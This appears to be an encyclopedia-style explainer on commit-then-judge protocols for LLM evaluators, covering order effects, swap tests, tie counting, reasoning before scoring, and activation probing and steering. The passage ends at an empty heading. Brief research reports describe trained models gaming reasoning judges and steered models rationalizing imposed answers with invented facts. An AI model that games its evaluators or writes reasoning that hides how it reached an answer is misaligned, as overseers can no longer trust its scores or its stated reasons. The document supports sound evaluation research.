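# Commit-then-judge protocols for LLM evaluators

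## What a commit-then-judge protocol is and how its effects are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that scores a text or chooses between texts. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, to label the data used to train new models on human preferences, and to check the output of other AI systems, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

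A commit-then-judge protocol is any procedure in which an LLM judge must write an explicit record before it gives its verdict. The record may contain reasons, criteria, notes of evidence, or the judge's own attempt at the task. Without such a record, a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the texts, such as the order of two answers or a mention that one of them is a revised draft. The protocol is meant to reduce these effects by tying the verdict to what the judge has already written.

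### Order effects and framing effects

A candidate is an answer being judged. In pairwise judging, the LLM judge reads two candidates together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores one candidate alone, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that both methods have drawbacks. Pairwise judging takes much more compute as systems are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pointwise judging can miss small differences between two good answers.

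Scoring and pairwise comparison can also give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers, fifty times in each mode. The average scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the same models kept picking winners in pairwise mode. A pairwise win is therefore not by itself evidence of a real difference in quality.

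An order effect is a change of verdict caused only by the order in which the judge reads the material. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the judge compares two answers to the task of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. One answer gives just the total, 5050, and the other gives the formula as well. The judge prefers whichever answer comes second and gives a plausible reason each time, citing more detail when it picks the formula and concision when it picks the bare total.

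In psychology, a framing effect is a change in people's decisions caused by presenting logically equivalent options differently. *FramingQA* (2026) applies this definition to language models. For LLM judges, it is useful to define the effect slightly more broadly, as a change of verdict caused by wording or context that has no bearing on quality. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares the scores judges give with no background information, with a note that the answer is a revision, and with a note that also gives the attempt number and an earlier score.

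Anchoring is the pull of a verdict towards something the judge has already seen, such as a label, an earlier score or the candidate itself. In the classic demonstration, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of UN members, while people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. LLM judges' verdicts may shift even without a misleading cue. When Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

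### The four choices behind a protocol

Many procedures amount to "explain yourself before you decide", and they can still work quite differently. It takes four choices to pin one down.

One is what goes into the record. The table gives the usual forms.

| Record | What the judge writes | What it has usually read by then | How the verdict uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation or analysis of the candidates | The task and one or both candidates | The judge scores or chooses after its own analysis |
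| Criteria | A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights and score descriptions | The task, sometimes the candidates too | The judge grades each candidate against the list |
| Evidence | Strengths, errors and quotations, usually without naming a winner | The task and the candidates | The judge weighs the notes, with or without the candidates in view |
| Own answer | A solution to the task | The task only | The judge accepts a candidate that matches its solution |

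The last row is answer-first judging, which Gozel (2026) calls commit-first judging in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. The judge solves the task, commits to that answer, and only then reads the candidate. This setting may not have a pair of candidates to swap, so a more natural measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts.

A designer must also decide how much of the source (the original task and candidate answers) the judge sees before it writes its record. If the judge sees both candidates before writing its notes, the order in which they appear can influence the notes, which is an order effect. A rubric that the judge writes before reading any candidate cannot have this effect, though it can still be a bad rubric.

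A record is locked if nobody, including the judge, may alter it after the judge has written it. In a single call (one request to the model and one reply), the judge can't remove its earlier sentences, but it can correct them in later ones. A system can prevent such corrections by storing the record and passing it to a new call.

And the final call may or may not still see the source. This is easy to overlook, because a protocol with good notes seems to need nothing else. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, separated the possibilities by comparing four protocols:

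- standard judging, in which one call reads both candidates, explains and decides;
- structured judging, in which one call must also list criteria and exact evidence before it decides;
- evidence lock, in which one call writes evidence without naming a winner, and another call decides from that locked record alone;
- pointwise lock, in which two calls each assess one candidate, and another call decides from the two locked assessments.

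Structured judging and evidence lock both require criteria and evidence, but only structured judging lets the judge see the candidates at the end. The locked versions were the ones whose agreement with human preferences fell.

Singh defines these protocols by what each call can read, because the order of the text doesn't reliably show the order in which the model made up its mind. Many current models reason at length before they produce any visible reply, so a model may reach its verdict before it writes the explanation that appears above it. A protocol can still control which information each call receives and make the record available for inspection.

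### The swap test

The standard way to detect an order effect in pairwise judging is to have the judge compare the same two candidates twice, in opposite orders. For a task with candidates X and Y, the judge sees X first in one call and Y first in a fresh call with the same instructions. Researchers then translate "the first one" and "the second one" back into X and Y. If the judge chose X both times, the order didn't change its verdict. If it chose the first slot both times, it picked X and then Y, so the swap reversed its verdict. Researchers call a lean towards the first slot primacy and a lean towards the second slot recency.

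Order inconsistency is the share of comparisons whose verdict changes when the two candidates swap places. If judges must always name a winner, a judge that always picks the first slot has an order inconsistency of 100%, and one that tosses a fair coin on each call averages 50%. Random error alone cannot raise the expected rate above 50%, so a rate well above that points to a real preference for a slot.

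In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed 66 of the 80 verdicts. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, even though the researchers had told ChatGPT not to let the order affect its judgment.

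High rates still occur, at least among small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates of 25%, 44% and 76% for three small models on the same sample of 1,120 pairs. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset.

These numbers depend heavily on which pairs of answers the researchers chose. With GPT-4 as the judge and the same instructions in both comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed 46.3% of verdicts when Vicuna was paired with ChatGPT, but only 5.0% when it was paired with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. When one answer is clearly better, a judge's preference for one position rarely changes the verdict. Testing whether a record reduces order effects therefore requires running the judge on the same pairs with and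 without the record.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a verdict that changes after a single swap may reflect noise rather than an order effect. To check for this, Shi and colleagues repeated each prompt and measured how often the judge returned its most common verdict, which they call repetition stability. They conclude that the order effects of capable judges are not due to chance. Yagubyan found that an average of 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict, but the order of the answers varied randomly across those trials, so order effects may account for some of that figure.

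Ties complicate the counting. If the judge may answer "equal", every swapped pair ends in one of four ways. Out of N pairs, let

- C be the number with the same winner in both orders,
- B the number in which the judge picks the same slot twice, which reverses the verdict,
- U the number with a tie in exactly one order,
- T the number with a tie in both orders.

Order inconsistency is then (B + U) / N, because a move from "X is better" to "equal" is also a change of verdict. The strict reversal rate is B / N, and the share of pairs with a stable winner is C / N. Two published rates may differ solely because of how they count ties. Shi and colleagues count a tie in only one order as inconsistent, whereas the long-form benchmark counts as inconsistent only a repeated choice of the same slot.

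A separate measure, agreement, shows whether the verdicts are right. It is the share of verdicts that match the human preference or the known correct answer. Singh averages it over both orders, so a judge gets half credit for a pair it calls correctly in only one order. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of recorded speech, is stricter and gives credit for a pair only if the decision is correct and the same in both orders.

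### What an "equal" option does to the figures

The most detailed recent measurements come from Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four language models summarize each of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then had four LLM judges compare the summaries in pairs. Each judge compared six pairs per article, or 1,200 swapped pairs in total. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, so they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, which lowered that share to 57%. They also ran everything in two layouts, with the article above or below the summaries.

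When the judges had to name a winner, the swap reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. A model's apparent preference for the first answer may therefore be due to the prompt's layout as much as to the model.

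Zarei and colleagues then changed the instructions only to let the judge answer "Equal". This should help, since a judge that cannot separate two summaries no longer has to guess. The table gives the results as percentages of all pairs.

| Judge and layout | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, "Equal" allowed | "Equal" in one order only | Order inconsistency, "Equal" allowed | Same winner in both orders, "Equal" allowed |
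|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 37.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 42.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 38.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 31.4 | 65.8 |
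| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 69.8 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 69.2 |

Strict reversals fell in seven of the eight rows, but order inconsistency, which counts every changed verdict, rose in six of them. With the article first, for example, GPT-5-mini's reversals dropped from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it now called the summaries equal in one order and named a winner in the other. Counting only reversals would show a large improvement and miss that its verdicts changed with order more often overall.

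DeepSeek-V3.1 is an exception. With the article first, it almost never used the new option, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The extra line in the prompt apparently strengthened its bias towards the first slot, which is itself a framing effect.

To measure noise, the researchers sent identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles. Between runs, up to 4.3% of the decided verdicts changed for the two judges that answer without extended reasoning, and 11% to 15% changed for the two that reason first. The overall reversal rates were steadier, moving by at most 5.7 points. A difference of two or three points between protocols in a single run is probably not worth interpreting.

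The same study tested a commit-then-judge protocol. The judge first wrote a short analysis of each summary without seeing the other, covering consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. A later call received the article, both summaries and both analyses, and compared the summaries on each criterion. Because each analysis was written independently, the same analyses could be used for both orders of presentation.

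These records lowered order inconsistency in all eight settings when an "Equal" option was available, but in only five without it. Together, the records and the "Equal" option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that had neither. Much of this large reduction comes from ties, since between 51% and 67% of the comparisons ended in "Equal" in both orders and only 9% to 29% had a stable winner.

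The weakest case is GPT-4o-mini with the article last. Order inconsistency fell from 82.2% to 36.4%, but the share of comparisons with a stable winner also fell, from 17.8% to 8.9%. When the judge still named a winner in both orders, it contradicted itself 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same layout contradicted itself in only 7% of such comparisons. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results cannot show whether any of these judges became more accurate.

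### Stability is not accuracy

A judge can give the same verdict in both answer orders and still be wrong. A judge that always answers "tie" has an order inconsistency of zero but is useless. One that always prefers the longer answer also has an order inconsistency of zero, even though it picks winners. Reducing order inconsistency is still worthwhile, because a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped must be wrong in at least one of the two orders.

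For a less extreme case, suppose people have a strict preference (no ties) on each of 100 pairs. The judge declares a tie in both orders on 60 pairs. It names a winner in both orders on the other 40, but on 5 of those the winner changes when the answers swap places. In the notation above, T = 60, B = 5, C = 35 and U = 0.

The judge flips on 5 of the 100 pairs, so its order inconsistency is 5%. Excluding the 60 ties raises it to 12.5%, or 5 of 40. Agreement cannot exceed 40%, because a tie never matches a strict preference. If agreement is averaged over both orders, the maximum falls to 37.5%, because even if all 35 stable verdicts are correct, each of the 5 flipped pairs is right in only one order. A second judge that always names a winner, flips on 20 pairs and gets the other 80 right would have an order inconsistency of 20% but an average agreement of 90%.

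A tie is the correct verdict when two answers are equally good, and forcing a choice only adds noise. But a drop in order inconsistency means little without knowing how many pairs still received a winner and how many of those winners were right. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swapping from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and chose not to adopt the change, partly because they could not tell whether the examples introduced new biases.

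An unstable judge can also be a fairly good one. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had small models compare 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, then checked the resulting rankings against teachers' comparisons. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated with the teachers' ranking almost equally well, at 0.68 and 0.69.

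Their explanation rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. It gives every text i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that text i beats text j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

When two strengths are close, this probability is near one half. Flipping the verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the strengths fit the results, by exactly the gap |θᵢ − θⱼ|. A flip therefore barely affects the fit when two texts are almost equally clear, but affects it a lot when one is very clear and the other very obscure. Flips are also more common between closely matched texts, where they have less effect. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones.

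Across the study's six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, too weak to be statistically reliable with only twelve data points. These results are encouraging for ranking many texts, but less so when a single verdict decides something, such as which of two drafts a user receives, because there are no other verdicts to average out the error.

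### Judging in both orders

The swap test is also the simplest remedy, because the verdicts from the two orders can be combined. Zheng and colleagues declared an answer the winner only if it won in both orders, and otherwise called the pair a tie. This rule is still in use, for instance in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). Wang and colleagues instead had the judge score both answers in each order and averaged each answer's scores from the two positions. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, averages the two outcomes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also lets the judge answer that it has no preference, and picks one of the two candidates at random when the two orders disagree.

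These remedies all work because a judge that simply prefers the first slot gives each candidate one win across the two orders. The wins cancel, so over many comparisons no system gains from its place in the prompt. However, the remedy cannot determine which of the two answers was better. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that judging twice doubles the time without making the judge itself more reliable.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the least reliable verdicts but leaves those pairs tied. In a test of relevance judgments for search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that this left between 24% and 45% of pairs without a winner. Every model was right on more than 85% of the remaining pairs.

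An alternative that needs only one judgment per pair is to pick the order at random. This removes the advantage of either position on average, but position can still affect any single verdict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judging in both orders worked better than random ordering for stronger judges that expressed their preferences on a continuous scale, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

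Wang and colleagues tested whether judging answers in both orders works better than asking again in the same order, using six samples per question in each case. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 60.9% of questions with all six samples in one order, and on 62.5% with three samples in each order. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Swapping the order did better for both models, but with 80 questions each gain amounts to only one to three questions. The judge explained itself before scoring in all of these runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing reasons helps.

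The baseline for every protocol that adds a record is to ask the plain question twice, swapping the order of the answers, which takes two calls per pair. Singh's standard and structured protocols take one call per order, evidence lock takes two, and pointwise lock takes three, so running them in both orders takes two, two, four and six calls respectively. If a four-call protocol beats only a single plain verdict, it has not yet beaten this baseline.

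## Writing reasons before the score

The simplest commit-then-judge protocol uses a single model call. The LLM judge reads the task and candidates, writes an analysis, and gives its score or choice at the end of the same reply. The analysis serves as the record, but the protocol doesn't lock it, and the judge can still see the task and candidates when it reaches its verdict. This applies chain-of-thought prompting to judging, since the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

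Writing reasons before the score makes the evaluator produce more text. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the truthfulness of political statements from 0 to 100. On one dataset, the model produced about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it gave only scores, 118,000 when it explained each score afterwards, and 314,000 when it explained first. The runs cost about $3, $10 and $23 respectively. The protocol is worth using only if it makes verdicts steadier or more accurate.

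### Why the order of writing might matter

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens before it. Let x be the prompt, r the written reasons and s the score. The probability of a whole reply then splits in one of two ways:

- score first: P(s, r | x) = P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)
- reasons first: P(r, s | x) = P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

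In the first line, r does not appear in the term for the score, so a score written first cannot depend on reasons written later. The reasons depend on the score and may merely justify it. In the second line, the score can depend on the reasons, but it may not, since a model could give the same score whatever reasons it had written.

A judge asked to explain its score gets a different prompt from one asked for only a number, and that difference alone may change the score, even if the explanation comes last. A fair test of writing order therefore has to compare two prompts that both ask for reasons, one before the score and one after.

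Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on the ChatGPT of the time. They used human ratings of news summaries and chatbot replies, each rated on four qualities. One prompt asked for only a number, another for a number and then an explanation, and a third for an analysis and then a number. They sampled twenty responses to each prompt and averaged the ratings.

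Asking for reasons improved agreement with human ratings. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation was 0.34 with a number only, 0.56 with the number first and 0.64 with the analysis first. Writing the analysis first gave the higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. On a second, rank-based measure, each order scored higher on two of the four qualities of the summaries. Chiang and Lee advised asking for reasons in either order, or averaging the two.

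Surprisingly, the number-first prompt also helped, even though the model wrote each score before the explanation and could not have drawn on it. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation pushes the model towards ratings that are easy to explain, and that people tend to give these ratings too. They also found that dropping the words "score only" raised almost all the correlations, although ChatGPT still mostly replied with a single number. So in 2023, much of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from the wording of the prompt.

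Chiang and Lee also ran a small test of framing effects. They put an irrelevant paragraph before the instructions, either telling the model to act as a human annotator or asking it to be helpful and harmless. Correlations fell significantly when the model could give only a number, but barely changed for the two prompts that asked for an explanation. One of those prompts asked for the explanation before the score and the other asked for it after, so the protection cannot have come from writing the reasons first.

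### Turning reasoning on and off

Users can switch extended reasoning on or off in some newer models. This allows a better experiment, because the same model can judge the same pairs with the same prompt in both modes.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared judging with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They tested three small models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged answer pairs from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is labeled as better, and saw each pair in both orders. Thinking mode raised agreement with the labels by about ten percentage points at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average across the benchmark's four categories rose from 79.1% to 89.7%, with 1.8 times the computation.

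Other ways of using extra computation did worse. Showing the 4-billion-parameter model seven worked examples added 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation of a plain verdict. Combining three plain verdicts took three times the computation and added less than one point.

The baseline of two plain calls could not have produced this gain by counting flipped verdicts as ties. Jayarao and colleagues tested each pair in both orders, so a pair whose verdict flipped already counted as half right, the same as a tie with half credit.

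The gain from thinking varies widely by task and model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking added one point on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety, but about 19 each on difficult chat comparisons and the reasoning category. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it added nothing on safety, where supplying a rubric worked much better. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on difficult chat with or without thinking, so thinking does not make up for a model being too weak for the task.

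The researchers also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict when they changed something irrelevant, using a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items. The first row of the table shows an order effect, and the other rows show framing effects.

| What the researchers changed | Verdict unchanged without thinking (%) | Verdict unchanged with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
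| Added a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Named the author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Named a social group to which the author belongs | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Added an irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Made the worse answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Order inconsistency fell by almost half, from 16.6% to 8.7%. Most of the drop came from the reasoning category, where the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, while on ordinary chat it was 95.25% in both modes. This suggests that much of the extra stability comes from the judge working out which answer is right. A judge that has checked the arithmetic, for example, is less likely to be swayed by the order of the answers.

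The row with named authors is the weakest. Its average rose by two points, but the share of unchanged verdicts on difficult chat comparisons fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. An analysis can look sensible and still be influenced by a cue like this. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) warn in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that even a judge that reasons through fixed criteria may rationalize a misleading label if nothing locks its evidence.

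Some of the improvement may also come from reduced noise, since both modes sampled replies with some randomness, and slightly more in the non-thinking mode.

### Taking the explanation away

With the standard prompt in SAGE, the test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the judge explains in detail before it decides. In a follow-up experiment, it gives only the verdict. The suite has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy half, the answers come from six models of very different strength. In the hard half, a single capable model wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality.

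The suite measures order inconsistency, counting a tie in only one order as a change. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts would have to change.

Judges still show a lot of order effects when they explain before scoring. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges when giving explanations, had an order inconsistency of 7.2% on the easy half and 25.0% on the hard half. GPT-5-Chat had 14.3% and 43.6%.

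Removing the explanations made most judges less stable on both halves. On the hard half, Qwen3-30B became 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes this difference to capability, with weak judges needing the written reasons and the strongest able to judge without them.

The study's figures suggest that reading is slightly too simple. With explanations, the supposedly weaker Qwen3-30B was steadier on hard pairs, with an order inconsistency of 41.3% against 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3. A more cautious reading is that some models rely on their written reasons more than others, and that a developer has to test the model in question. The experiment also never places the explanation after the verdict, so it cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of asking for them.

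Having a model reason more seems to help less than having it reason at all. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings, improved its stability only a little.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which comparisons benefit from reasoning. They ran Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, with and without reasoning, and compared the change in agreement with the number of extra tokens used. Math and coding had the largest gains, both overall and relative to the extra tokens used. On safety and factual knowledge, the gains were small, and agreement sometimes fell. The larger models had less to gain because their verdicts without reasoning were already better.

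The researchers read individual cases and found three patterns. Reasoning helped when a correct verdict required checking something, such as the intermediate steps of a proof. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, as with short factual questions, where both modes usually agreed. It did harm when the analysis widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

A judge could in principle reason only where it pays. Zhang and colleagues train a router, a small model that looks at each comparison z and picks the mode a, with a = 1 for reasoning and a = 0 for a direct verdict. If r(z, a) is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c(z, a) is the number of tokens used, and C is the budget, the router should

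maximize the average of r(z, a), while keeping the average of c(z, a) at or below C.

A router trained on one mix of questions may overspend or choose badly on another, so the researchers optimize it for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data. In practice, they reweight the training cases. When they estimate accuracy, case i gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ), where r̄ is the average result and τ sets how strongly the weights differ, so wrongly judged cases count for more. They do the same for cost, giving more weight to expensive cases. In their tests, this router gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost on unfamiliar data than the alternatives.

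The study measured agreement only, so it doesn't show whether the comparisons on which reasoning hurt also became less stable under swapping.

Judges also supply the training signal for other models, which can learn to exploit them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges for training models on tasks without a checkable answer. Models trained with reasoning judges were better according to a stronger reference judge, provided the reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning and used enough reasoning effort. But judges that wrote reasons first could still be gamed. With enough training, even the small Llama-3.1-8B found patterns of text that fooled much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

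### How one line of reasoning narrows the score

Writing reasons first has a less obvious drawback for a judge that scores candidates one at a time. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. A system usually keeps the most likely score or draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it has access to the probabilities, it can instead use them to take a weighted mean of the scores.

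Suppose a judge scores two candidates from 1 to 9 and gives no reasons.

| Score | Probability for X | Probability for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, so the verdict is a tie. The means are

X: 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.35

Y: 6 × 0.35 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.10 = 6.75

and X wins by 0.6 points. The judge favored X all along, and keeping only the top score threw that information away.

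Now let the judge write an analysis first. The probability of a score, taken over everything the judge might write, is

P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible analyses r. One analysis may stress a candidate's clarity and lead to an 8, another may stress a small omission and lead to a 7. The judge writes only one of them, and after that the score is nearly settled. The uncertainty has moved from the score to the choice of analysis, where a single reply no longer shows it.

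This can lower agreement. Suppose each candidate gets one analysis, and the analyses lead to the scores in the table with the probabilities shown there. X then beats Y 55% of the time, ties 36% and loses 9%. If X really is better and a tie counts as half right, the expected agreement is 73%. The mean of the direct scores would pick X every time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, expressed on a nine-point scale, was about 0.8 points without reasons and 0.3 points with them. They then compared agreement for four judges, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The table shows their overall RewardBench results in percent, with half credit for ties. When the judge chose between two candidates, the researchers presented them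 in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities.

| Judge | Most likely score, reasons first | Most likely score, no reasons | Mean score, reasons first | Mean score, no reasons | Choice of two, reasons first | Choice of two, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
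| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

When the judges scored each candidate alone, dropping the reasons added 6.5 points on average if the system used the mean, but only 1.4 points if it used the most likely score. The researchers also tested judges that read both candidates and scored each one. With the mean, judging without reasons did better in 30 of 40 settings across both kinds of scoring, counting each RewardBench category and a second dataset separately.

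Ties explain much of the difference. Without reasons, the two candidates' most likely scores were equal on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. The better candidate had the higher mean score on about 70% of those tied pairs.

The last two columns show the opposite result for the small judges. When they had to choose between two candidates, all three did better with reasons, and Prometheus-2-7B did slightly worse than chance without them. Wang, Zhang and Choi think a direct comparison is harder for the model, so for a weak judge the help from reasoning outweighs the lost spread. This fits the results with thinking mode, which also came from small judges choosing between two answers.

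The narrowing comes from writing a single analysis, and averaging over several can undo it. Chiang and Lee averaged twenty replies per text, so each of their analysis-first ratings drew on twenty analyses. That may partly explain why reasons looked so useful in their tests, though twenty analyses cost twenty times as much as one.

### Is the verdict already there before the reasons?

All of this leaves open whether the written reasons produce the verdict or merely justify one that the model has already reached.

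In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied whether five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) fix their answers before they write out their reasoning. As a model processes a token, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, that each layer updates in turn. The researchers examined whether the final answer can already be predicted from the activations at the last token before the reasoning.

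They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether some behavior is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each kind they built a linear probe, a simple detector, in these steps:

1. Let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, and save the activations x from just before the reasoning begins.
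2. Average the activations over the questions that ended in "yes" to get μ_yes, and over those that ended in "no" to get μ_no.
3. Take the difference, w = μ_yes − μ_no, as the direction that separates the two answers.
4. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the activations point along w, using the cosine of the angle between them. A higher value predicts "yes".

The researchers shuffled which answer was labeled A and which B, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preferred letter.

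They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For anachronisms and social behavior, every model scored at least 0.988. For sports, the range was 0.81 to 0.96, with four of the five models above 0.9. For logical deduction, it was only 0.69 to 0.88. These figures are for the best layer of each model, so they slightly overstate the probes' performance.

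Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction. The 9-billion-parameter model got 65.4% of those questions right when it answered directly and 89.6% when it reasoned first. On social questions, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. This suggests that the models work out the answer to a logic problem partly in the text, while the other answers are mostly available beforehand. That interpretation fits the differences between tasks better than those between models, because the 9-billion-parameter model had both the largest gain from reasoning on logic and the most successful logic probe.

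A simpler experiment supports this. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with three dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. When they instead replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and supported the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on the anachronism questions more than half the time. So a model can have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change that answer when given a bad argument.

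### Pushing the answer

A probe may pick up something that only correlates with the answer. To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing, so that x became x + αw. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they added a random direction of the same length at right angles to w.

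Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing along the random direction in every combination of model and task, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. A strong enough push along the random direction still changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model broke down and began to guess.

In the reasoning that came with the changed answers, the model sometimes invented a fact to support the new answer, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Text with both faults became more common at higher strengths. An invented fact that fits the imposed answer looks much like a rationalization, and a reader who saw only the text would have no sign that the answer had come from elsewhere.

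The researchers pushed on every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the answer itself, so part of the effect may come from nudging the final word directly without changing any earlier decision. They acknowledge this and propose stopping the push before the answer begins. They also tested one model trained to reason at length, and could predict its answer to some extent but seldom change it. None of the tasks involved judging, so the results apply to LLM judges only by analogy.

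### Predicting an order flip from activations

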